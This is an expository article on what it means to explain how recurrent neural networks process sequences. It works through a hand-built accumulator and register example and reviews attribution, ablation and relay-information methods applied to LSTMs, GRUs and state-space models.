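# What counts as explaining how a recurrent neural network processes information over time

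## How a recurrent network carries information forward

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as words, audio samples or sensor readings, one element at a time. It stores information about the elements it has processed in a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition, machine translation and modelling music. Training sets the network's weights from examples, so nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Explaining the network means recovering that procedure, or some useful part of it, and researchers disagree about what counts as having done so.

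### The update rule, the readout and unrolling

Two functions define a recurrent network. The update rule F computes the new hidden state from the previous one and the current input:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, and h_t is the hidden state after the network has read x_t. The starting state h_0 is usually all zeros. The readout g turns the hidden state into an output, y_t = g(h_t). Each component of the hidden state is called a unit, or in some papers a "node", "neuron" or "cell". The network applies the same parameters at every step, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the sequence (*Dive into Deep Learning*, chapter "Recurrent Neural Networks").

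For a sequence of four inputs one can write out all the steps at once:

h_4 = F(F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), x_4)

A recurrent network that reads four inputs can be drawn as a feedforward network (one in which signals travel only from input to output) with four layers that share their weights, each of which receives one new input. Researchers call this unrolling the network in time, and they train recurrent networks by passing the error backwards through the unrolled copies. Unrolling also complicates explanation, because each unit appears once per step, with the same weights but different activity, and may serve a different function at different steps. The diagram also changes with the number of inputs, so an explanation of the network on four inputs may not hold for five.

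### What the hidden state has to contain

Earlier inputs affect a recurrent network's later states and outputs only through its current hidden state. If two input histories lead to the same hidden state and the later inputs also match, every later state and output must match, because F and g receive identical arguments from that point on. So if a task requires different answers for two histories when both are followed by the same inputs, even for just one such continuation, a network that solves the task must be in a different hidden state after each history.

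Control theorists reached the same idea by studying machines and chemical plants. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify now to predict its behaviour later. *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems* (2022) defines state in terms of histories. Two histories put a system in the same state when the same later inputs would always produce the same later outputs after either one.

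A network's hidden state need not be minimal in Kalman's sense. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the state could store every input so far, though this would take extra memory and computation. So the task determines the minimum that the state must distinguish, and only the state's size and precision limit what else it can hold.

### Plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs

The plain recurrent network computes

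h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squashes each unit's value into the range between −1 and 1. In an early design by Elman from 1990, which *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes, each hidden unit had a companion "context unit" that held a copy of its value from the previous step. The matrix U does the same job without the companions. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, stress that a plain unit replaces its content at every step. If an old value is to survive, the weights have to recompute it each time.

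The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gives each unit a memory cell c_t and three gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and its own state:

c_t = f_t · c_{t-1} + i_t · c̃_t  
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell content is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the newly computed content c̃_t is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell content reaches the rest of the network. While f_t is close to 1 and i_t is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. Both c_t and h_t pass to the next step, so an LSTM's hidden state, in the sense of everything it carries forward, includes both.

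The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, drops the separate cell and blends old and new directly:

h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t-1} + z_t · h̃_t

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the update gate z_t to a valve that mixes hot and cold water, because the more of the candidate value h̃_t it lets in, the less of the old state it keeps. A reset gate scales down the old state used to compute the candidate. When that gate is near 0, the network computes the candidate as if the current input were the first in the sequence.

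Chung and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On raw speech in sequences of length 8,000, the plain network's average test error (a negative log-probability, so lower is better) was 7.62, against 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. On four collections of polyphonic music, the three performed similarly. They called the experiments preliminary and did not determine how much each gate contributed. The results show that gating helped on the speech data, but not how the trained networks used it.

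State-space models such as Mamba, which update a fixed-size state linearly at each step, have since brought recurrence back into language models. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art production models now interleave recurrent layers with attention layers, which can access each earlier word directly.

### One task, two networks

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) mentions a task small enough to work through by hand. Each input is −1, 0 or +1, and at the end of the sequence the network reports whether the sum was positive or negative. Because the sum can also be exactly zero, let the network report instead whether the sum is above zero. One can then write down two networks for the task without training.

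The accumulator has a single unit, which starts at 0 and follows the rule h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t. Its readout outputs yes if the unit's value is above 0.

The register has four units, which also start at 0. At each step, every stored value moves one unit along, the value in the fourth unit drops out, and the new input goes into the first unit. The readout adds the four stored values and outputs yes if the total is above zero. The two networks run as follows on the sequence (+1, −1, +1, 0).

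| Step | Input | Accumulator | Register | Total in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, −1, 1) | 1 |

Both networks answer yes. They agree on every sequence of up to four inputs, because the register has not yet lost any input and its total is still the true sum. Someone who saw only the answers to these 120 sequences (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) could not tell the networks apart, and neither could a training procedure that scored only those answers.

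The accumulator and the register give different answers for the sequence (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The accumulator goes to 1 and stays there. In the register, the 1 moves along one unit at each step and drops out at the fifth, which leaves (0, 0, 0, 0) and the answer no. The register is wrong when the first input is +1 and the other four sum to 0 (19 sequences), or when the first is −1 and the other four sum to 1 (16 sequences). It is therefore right on 208 of the 243 possible sequences of five inputs, about 86 percent.

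The accumulator also discards the order of the inputs, while the register preserves the order of the last four, and its later answers can depend on that order. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same total, but after one more 0 the totals are 1 and 0. Other differences inside the register never affect the output, such as the difference between (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). Both totals stay above zero after the next input, whatever it is, and after a second input the two registers hold identical values. *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) calls such states indistinguishable, meaning that no continuation of the input makes the outputs differ.

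An LSTM cell can come close to keeping a running sum, as an accumulator does, if its forget and input gates both stay near 1. It then keeps nearly all of the old content and adds nearly all of the new. A GRU unit cannot do this directly. It has a single update gate, so the more new content it adds, the less old content it keeps. The unit's value also stays between −1 and 1, so it would have to store the sum at a reduced scale, such as a hundredth of its size, or share the task with other units. A plain tanh unit has the same limited range. The same algorithm can therefore look different in different architectures.

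### What there is to explain

A request to explain one of these networks could mean several things. It could be a question about a single output, such as why the accumulator answered yes to (+1, −1, +1, 0). A good answer to that question may mention the inputs and values of that run and not apply to any other.

Someone else may want to know why the network is right on all sequences of up to four inputs. This question is about behaviour over a class of inputs, so an answer has to cover all 120 runs, preferably without listing them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, sets itself a problem of this type in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks it released in January 2026. One of these networks has two units and ten parameters. It reads two random numbers and has to point to the second-largest, and it errs about once in 13,000 attempts.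 ARC wants to understand why the network is so accurate across the whole distribution of random inputs, which no single run can show.

When sequences grow to five inputs, the accumulator still succeeds but the register starts to fail. Trained networks fail in a similar way. Hintze and colleagues note that a plain network trained on ten inputs may answer flawlessly right after the tenth, yet fail if an eleventh, empty input comes first. They therefore trained some of their 12-unit networks with a fixed delay of one to five empty steps before the answer and others with a random delay in that range, then tested all of them at delays from zero to nine. An empty step also breaks the register on (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but this kind of failure does not by itself show that a network contains a register. A single unit that lost a fifth of its value at every step, with a readout that answered yes only above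 one half, would fail on the same sequence because the stored 1 would have faded to about 0.41 by the end.

An account that fits the tested behaviour perfectly may still misdescribe what the network computes. For example, "It answers yes when the inputs sum to more than zero" is true of both networks on every sequence of up to four inputs, but it is wrong about the register in 35 cases at length five.

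With the weights (three for the accumulator and 24 for the register, counting the zeros and the readout), one can rerun any sequence and print every intermediate value. But for a single output, the printout doesn't identify which inputs or units the output depended on. Rerunning all 120 short sequences confirms that the answers are right, but it only produces a longer printout. No printout can cover sequences of every length, so that requires an argument. The argument for the accumulator is short. Its unit starts at zero and each step adds the current input, so after t steps it holds the sum of the first t inputs, for every t. The weights make this true, but someone had to think of describing the unit as holding the sum.

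That statement would be much harder to find with other weights. Grigoryeva and Ortega show how to construct different networks with identical behaviour by re-expressing the hidden state in new coordinates. If the register's state is multiplied by any invertible four-by-four matrix and the weights are adjusted to compensate, every output stays the same, but the pattern of ones and zeros can turn into a block of unremarkable decimals. A tanh on every unit would rule out most of these changes of coordinates, but training scores a network on its outputs, not on how legible its weights are.

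*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what we would still need in order to understand a network if we knew every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. We are usually close to this position with artificial networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that after training an image classifier we have all its weights and elementary operations, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) asks only for a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values, and grants that a satisfying one may not exist for every trained network. Even small networks can be hard to understand. ARC has put its networks online, and its researchers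 have failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters. Why is a complete list of those parameters not an explanation, and what would have to be added to make it one?

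## What explainable AI wants from a sequence model, and what input attributions deliver

What an explanation must add to the list of parameters depends on who is asking for it and what they want to do with it. The field of explainable AI tries to make trained systems understandable to the people who build them, check them or are affected by their decisions. Much of its work on sequence models produces input attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a particular output.

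### Who asks, and what they would accept

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that demand for interpretability arises because tests score a model on its predictions, while the people who deploy it also care about things that are hard to score, such as whether its decisions are ethical or legal. He finds that researchers use "interpretability" to refer to several aims, including trust, causal insight and fairness, and asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

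In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) sorts the aims of explainable AI by who is asking. He takes four questions from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system does, why, how, and where in the hardware. "Why" here means which regularity in the world the system's behaviour tracks. Zednik's running example is a system that estimates the risk of a loan. Suppose this system is a recurrent network that reads 36 months of an applicant's bank records.

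An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know which facts counted against her. On Zednik's account, she doesn't need to know how the network represents or manipulates those facts. Lipton adds that she must be able to contest the explanation, so it should make falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if they are false. "Two missed payments in March pushed your score over the limit" would qualify, because she may be able to show that she paid.

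A developer looking for a fault wants to know which part of the records the network processes incorrectly, and then what to change. Zednik therefore assigns the "how" question to developers. They can test an answer by making the repair it suggests, which should remove the fault if the answer is right.

An auditor asks about a class of cases, for example whether the network ever treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. Explanations of single decisions help her only to the extent that together they provide evidence about all the applicants the bank is likely to see.

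Some scientists use a network to learn about the world and want a hypothesis they can test by other means. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. An attribution could correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a reader would still be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people. Other scientists study the network itself and want to know what it computes and how. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses "explainability" for understanding a system's outputs and "interpretability" for understanding its internal workings, and it counts attribution as a method of explainability.

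### How attribution works on a recurrent network

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output score f changes with it. In a network unrolled over T steps, the chain rule gives that rate as

∂f/∂x_t = ∂f/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t

Each step between the input and the end of the sequence contributes one factor. If the factors are small, early inputs get low scores, which is correct when the network no longer retains information about them. But a factor can also be small because a unit or gate is at the flat end of its range, where a small change in the input has no effect but a large one might.

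Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays roughly constant down to the inputs. This works for sums. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and a product has no obvious shares. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information without being information themselves. If p_t is the content that a memory cell adds at step t, and p_t depends only on the current input, then the input k steps before the end receives

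f_T · f_{T−1} · … · f_{T−k+1} · p_{T−k} · C

where the f's are forget gates and C is the same for all steps. With every forget gate at 0.8, an input four steps back keeps about 41 percent of its weight. With the gates at 1 it keeps all of it.

The rule can miss an input that acts only through a gate. Suppose an applicant's income produces a signal of 0.8, and a gate controlled by her place of birth multiplies that signal by 0.9 if she was born in the country and by 0.1 if she was not. The cell then adds 0.72 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. In both cases, the rule assigns the full amount to income and nothing to place of birth. Arras and colleagues also propose simplified LSTMs in which inputs cannot affect the gates directly, but a developer would have to choose such a design before training.

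Contextual decomposition scores phrases as well as single words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split the LSTM's hidden state at every step into two vectors, h_t = β_t + γ_t, where β_t holds what the chosen phrase contributed alone and γ_t holds everything that involves other words. To carry the split through a tanh, they average over the orders in which the terms could arrive. For two terms,

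L(y_1) = ½ [tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2)]

If both terms equal 1, each gets 0.48, and the two shares add up to tanh(2), or 0.96. The method then multiplies out the products of gates and signals and assigns each cross-term to β or γ. Finally, applying the readout weights to β gives the phrase's score. For "used to be my favorite", Murdoch and colleagues report that their method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the older methods they tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. β and γ always add up to the hidden state, but the split between them is partly a matter of convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) cautions that, because words interact nonlinearly, the decomposition only approximates a word's effect on the prediction.

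In state-space models such as Mamba the state changes linearly, so the weight of each input is easier to write down. With a single state variable, the update is h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t and the output is y_t = c_t h_t. Substituting each step into the next shows that an earlier input x_s enters y_t with the weight

c_t · a_t · a_{t−1} · … · a_{s+1} · b_s

The a's play the same role as the LSTM's forget gates. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) computes weights of this type between the words in each layer of Mamba and averages them into one importance score per word. Mamba's coefficients depend on the input, so a word can also change the output by changing a coefficient, and its weight doesn't include that effect. MambaLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba, has to handle the same products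 of values and input-dependent coefficients.

### Testing the scores

Testing an attribution method requires a task where the right scores are known. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used arithmetic for this in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of random numbers and output the sum of two of them, which were marked by the input format. They trained other single-unit LSTMs to subtract the second of the marked numbers from the first. There were 50 networks for each task, each tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good method should assign all the relevance to the two marked numbers, and its scores should rise and fall with their values.

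Gradient times input, LRP with the signal-take-all rule, contextual decomposition and occlusion (setting one input to zero and recording the change in output) all passed the addition test, with correlations above 0.999. Their results differed on subtraction, where the correlation should be near 1 for the first number and near −1 for the second. The last column of the table comes from a test on film reviews, described below.

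| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers | Word-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% | 66 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% | 97 |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% | 15 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% | 92 |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% | 96 |

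Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks were never trained on sequences missing one of the two numbers. Contextual decomposition probably failed because saturated gates made its linear approximation inaccurate. Arras and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems.

The word-removal test deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of relevance, and measured how far an LSTM's accuracy fell on sentences it had originally classified correctly. A score of 0 means no better than deleting words at random, and 100 matches a version of occlusion that uses predicted probabilities. Contextual decomposition scored 92 despite having failed at subtraction, probably because a method can lower accuracy by identifying a few strongly emotional words, even if it hasn't captured the effects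 of word order.

Murdoch and colleagues had tested contextual decomposition differently, by comparing its word scores on film reviews with the weights of a logistic regression, a simple model that scores each word separately. The correlation was 0.76. Arras and colleagues object that agreement with this model is a poor standard because it ignores word order, which the LSTM can use. The subtraction result supports their objection. Their own test is also incomplete, because it leaves out markers, inputs that only tell the network which numbers to use. They left these out because it is unclear what score a marker should get. Words like "not" raise the same difficulty, since they work partly by changing the effect of other words.

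Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran a much larger test and got worse results. They generated 70 synthetic datasets in which each example had 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 entries. In a subset of entries they added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew where the useful information was. They trained four architectures, including an LSTM, and applied ten attribution methods to the models that classified more than 95 percent of examples correctly. They then replaced the highest-scoring entries with fresh random values and measured how much accuracy fell. For the LSTM, they saw no clear difference in the drop between replacing entries that a method had chosen and replacing entries chosen at random.

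Across the architectures, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features. They tended to give high scores to nearly all 50 features in an important step. Ismail and colleagues improved the maps substantially by scoring whole time steps, then scoring the features within the important ones, and multiplying the two scores.

These results don't contradict the success on arithmetic. The ten methods included neither contextual decomposition nor LRP with the signal-take-all rule, and the arithmetic network, with one unit and two relevant numbers, is a far easier case. As Ismail and colleagues point out, an accurate network may also ignore some informative entries. A method that correctly gives those entries low scores is then scored lower itself. They also found that the methods whose selected entries lowered accuracy fastest when removed usually had the lowest precision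 and recall, which is a reason for caution about the high word-removal scores in the table.

Later work has mostly widened the range of models. *WinTSR* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on simple models such as LSTMs and GRUs and for testing mostly classification. Its framework covers more than 20 recent time-series models and more than 10 attribution methods, on both classification and regression. Mohan and colleagues tested their analysis of Mamba by amplifying selected parts of the network's internal activity, which raised performance by an average of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. However, they selected those parts by how much the parts varied and how much damage removing them caused, so the gain is weak evidence that the word scores were right.

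### Equal attributions, different mechanisms

Even a perfect attribution method would leave something out, as the accumulator and the register show. The accumulator keeps a running sum, while the register stores the last four inputs and adds them up. A small change in the inputs almost never flips their yes-or-no answers, so those answers have no useful gradient, and the attributions below are for the total instead.

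On (+1, −1, +1, 0), gradient times input gives the scores (1, −1, 1, 0) for both networks. Each input enters the accumulator's total with a weight of 1. The register holds each input in its own unit, and its readout also gives each unit a weight of 1. Both networks therefore compute x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 for any four inputs, so any method that depends only on how the total responds to the inputs must give them the same scores on every four-input sequence. But when a fifth input arrives, the register drops the first one, while the accumulator keeps it in the total.

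LRP follows the internal steps, so it could in principle tell the networks apart. On this sequence it does, but only because the accumulator's value happens to be 0 after the second input, where LRP's rule for sums would require dividing 0 by 0. Researchers usually add a small constant to avoid this, which makes the accumulator's scores (0, 0, 1, 0), while the register's stay at about (1, −1, 1, 0). On (+1, +1, −1, 0), where the running sum never returns to zero after the first input, LRP gives both networks about (1, 1, −1, 0).

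Longer sequences do separate the two networks.

| Sequence | Accumulator | Register | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, +1, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0) | both yes |
| (+1, +1, +1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | both yes |
| (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | yes and no |

Both answers in the middle row are right, but the scores already show that the register has lost its first input. So attribution can expose a weakness before it causes an error, but only if someone tries five inputs, and the scores on four inputs give no reason to do that.

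Some pairs of networks can't be told apart by their input attributions on any sequence. Take a network with two units, one that counts the +1s and one that counts the −1s, and a readout that subtracts the second count from the first. Its total and its gradient times input scores match the accumulator's on every sequence. The mechanisms still differ, and the difference would matter if no unit could hold a value above 10. Given 21 inputs that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1, the accumulator never goes above 1 and correctly answers yes. The counting network receives eleven +1s and ten −1s, but both counts stop at 10, so its total is 0 and it answers no.

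### Where attribution is enough

The value of attribution depends on the aim, so none of this is a defect. The scores on (+1, −1, +1, 0) are correct for both networks, because both totals depend on the inputs in that way, and someone who asked only about that dependence has a complete answer. Lipton accepts that an explanation can be useful without showing how a model works, and Zednik argues that several kinds of explanation of the same system can be equally legitimate.

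For the rejected applicant, a well-tested attribution is usually enough if the bank also corrects the disputed record and runs the network again. The second run is needed because a high score doesn't show that the decision depended on that input. On (+1, +1, 0, 0), for example, the accumulator outputs yes and each +1 gets a score of 1, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

Attribution is also useful to scientists who want hypotheses about the world, since they will have to test those hypotheses against other evidence anyway. It is less useful to the auditor. If place of birth often gets a high score, she has something to investigate, but consistently low scores don't show that the network ignores it, because an input that acts through a gate can score zero and still change the decision.

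Input attributions give a developer about half of what they need. When their LSTM misclassified the review "it never fails to engage us", Arras and colleagues saw from the scores that the network had not taken "never" into account. They then tried shorter versions and found that it did respond to the word in "never engages us". They suspected that the strongly negative "fails" had outweighed it. Scores like these show a developer where in the input to look and what to test next, but not what to change in the network. The register's zero on (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0) shows that the first input has no effect, but to repair the network a developer would have to know that it stores each input in a separate unit and has run out of units.

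A scientist studying the network itself needs that kind of knowledge from the start, and input scores don't contain it. But LRP also assigns relevance to every hidden unit on its way back to the inputs, and Arras and colleagues expected such methods to help identify important hidden units.

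## Finding the units responsible for a behaviour

Asking which hidden units are responsible for a behaviour can mean asking which are selective, informative or necessary. A unit is selective if its activity tracks something, for example if it is high inside quotation marks and low outside them. It is informative if knowing its value reduces uncertainty about that thing. It is necessary if removing its contribution makes the behaviour fail, a test called ablation or knockout. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed ablation as a general method for language networks. They erased hidden units or input words and recorded how the network's decisions changed.

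### Units that track something

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one memory cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character, so the cell acted as a line-length counter. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on until the quotation closed, in one case for about 230 characters. Training had passed errors back through only 100 steps, so the network could not have learned directly from a quotation that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

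The coloured text shows that these cells are selective, but not that the network relies on the quote cell when it predicts a closing quotation mark, because other cells may hold the same information. The coloured text can also mislead readers about what a cell is selective for. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a neuron that researchers first labelled "horse racing". Newly written examples showed that it responded to racing in general.

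In image classifiers, a unit's selectivity for a class has been a poor guide to whether the network needs that unit. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.095 between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from ablating it, in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in LSTMs, where dropping an arbitrary neuron barely changed overall accuracy, but dropping the neurons most specialised for a label sharply reduced accuracy on that label. Ablation experiments therefore have to measure the specific behaviour in question.

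### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. After the network had processed a film review from the IMDB website, a threshold on a single unit classified the review as positive or negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the sentiment information the network retained.

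The other units could also hold the same information, so the two accuracies don't support that conclusion. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) checked this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in percent.

| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full IMDB reviews |
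|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.66 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On the film-review sentences, most of these classifiers scored higher than the one that used the sentiment neuron alone.

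However, they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and then retrained the classifier. The language model still ran with all its units, and some of the others may have got their information about sentiment from the sentiment neuron at earlier steps. So the experiment shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the final state, but not whether the language model needs the neuron to write or predict reviews.

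When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at +1 during text generation, the model wrote positive reviews. At −1 it wrote negative ones, though some of these also contained positive sentences. The neuron can therefore influence what the model writes. This doesn't show that the neuron is necessary, since the model might write equally consistent reviews without it.

It is also unclear how much of a review the final state summarises. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. Averaging the units' values over the whole sentence kept accuracy at 89.13 percent. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

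### Number units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated units in a running language model to study how it matches a verb to its subject. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the model has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes the singular "car". They counted the model as correct if it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets".

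"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" fixed each of the network's 1,300 units at zero in turn and measured how accurately it still predicted the verb's number. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance when the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject. The paper's results table shows a dash in place of any drop of less than 10 percent.

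| Test sentences | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The last row shows that the effect of ablation depends heavily on the test sentences. Ablating the singular unit made little difference on sentences from real text, and Lakretz and colleagues identified its function only because they had built sentences in which the nouns conflict in number.

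Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units in the second layer that hold the number of the most recent noun, so the first row does not show that "the boys greet" needs no number units. These units lose the subject's number when another noun arrives, but they are sufficient when the verb directly follows the subject. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size. Ablating single units had not revealed this because the remaining units could still supply the number. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) both warn that this kind of redundancy makes single-unit ablations hard to interpret.

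Lakretz and colleagues also looked for what controls the two number units and found unit 1150, which is active from the subject until the verb. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so while it is active they keep their old content and ignore new nouns. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such "syntax units" as signalling to the number units when to store and release their information. This evidence comes from the connections between units, and it shows how they interact as well as which ones matter.

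### Measuring what a group of units relays

Lakretz and colleagues could test their ten units together because other evidence had already identified them. Without such evidence, researchers would have to test every possible group, and even 12 units form 4,095 groups. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) proposed a measure of how much information a group passes from input to output, and a faster search. Hintze and colleagues later applied both to recurrent networks.

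Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone guessing a yes-or-no value, with both answers equally likely, faces 1 bit of uncertainty. The information that a unit carries about the value is the amount by which seeing the unit reduces that uncertainty. The relay information of a group of units is

I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

Here X_in is the fact the network has to report, such as whether an object was large or small, and X_out is the network's answer. Y_R stands for the values of the chosen units and Y_0 for the values of all the others. The formula measures the information that the input, the answer and the chosen units share, beyond what the other units already supply. It can be rewritten in terms of ordinary shared information I:

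I_R = I(X_in; X_out | Y_0) − I(X_in; X_out | Y_0, Y_R)

If the network always answers correctly and its units together determine the answer, the second term is zero. This leaves only the uncertainty about X_in when the states of all units outside the chosen group are known. If those other units already determine X_in, the chosen group relays no information. Hintze and Adami conditioned on the other units because a unit that plays no part in the task might still copy one that does. They expected such copies to be more common in recurrent networks.

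The search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best option at each step without looking ahead. It starts with all the units in the relaying group, tries taking each one out, and permanently removes the one whose removal loses the least information. Repeating this until one unit is left ranks the units from least to most important. For 20 units, this took about 30 seconds, compared with 24 hours for checking every group. Fewer than 0.9 percent of groups carried more information than the ones the search had found.

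Hintze and Adami tested the method on a network in which they already knew which hidden units recognised each digit. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise a different handwritten digit, and joined them into a single network with 20 hidden units. The method correctly identified the pair of units for each digit. In this network, relay information explained at least 75 percent of the variation in the damage done by knockouts. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits at once, it explained at least 45 percent, and the information about each digit was spread over many units.

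### Relay information in recurrent networks

Hintze and colleagues used two tasks that each require the network to remember three yes-or-no facts. In the memory task, the network receives readings from three sensors and later outputs whether each one went above or below its average. In the block task, it receives camera input of a moving block and outputs the block's size, direction and brightness, so it also has to combine information from several steps.

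They trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with 12 recurrent units and a readout with three outputs. The delay before the answer was either fixed at one to five empty steps or random, which gave six delay regimes. They trained 20 networks for each combination of architecture, task and delay regime, 720 in all. They replaced any network that failed to reach 98 percent accuracy within 2,000 rounds of training.

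For every network, they calculated how much information each unit relayed about each of the three facts. According to the methods section, they did this separately for each time step, and only after all the information had entered the network, to exclude computations still in progress. (Some of their plots for the memory task nevertheless cover all 15 steps, including those before the last fact arrives.) The measurements therefore show how the networks hold facts they already have, but not how a network in the block task computes the direction of movement from a series of images.

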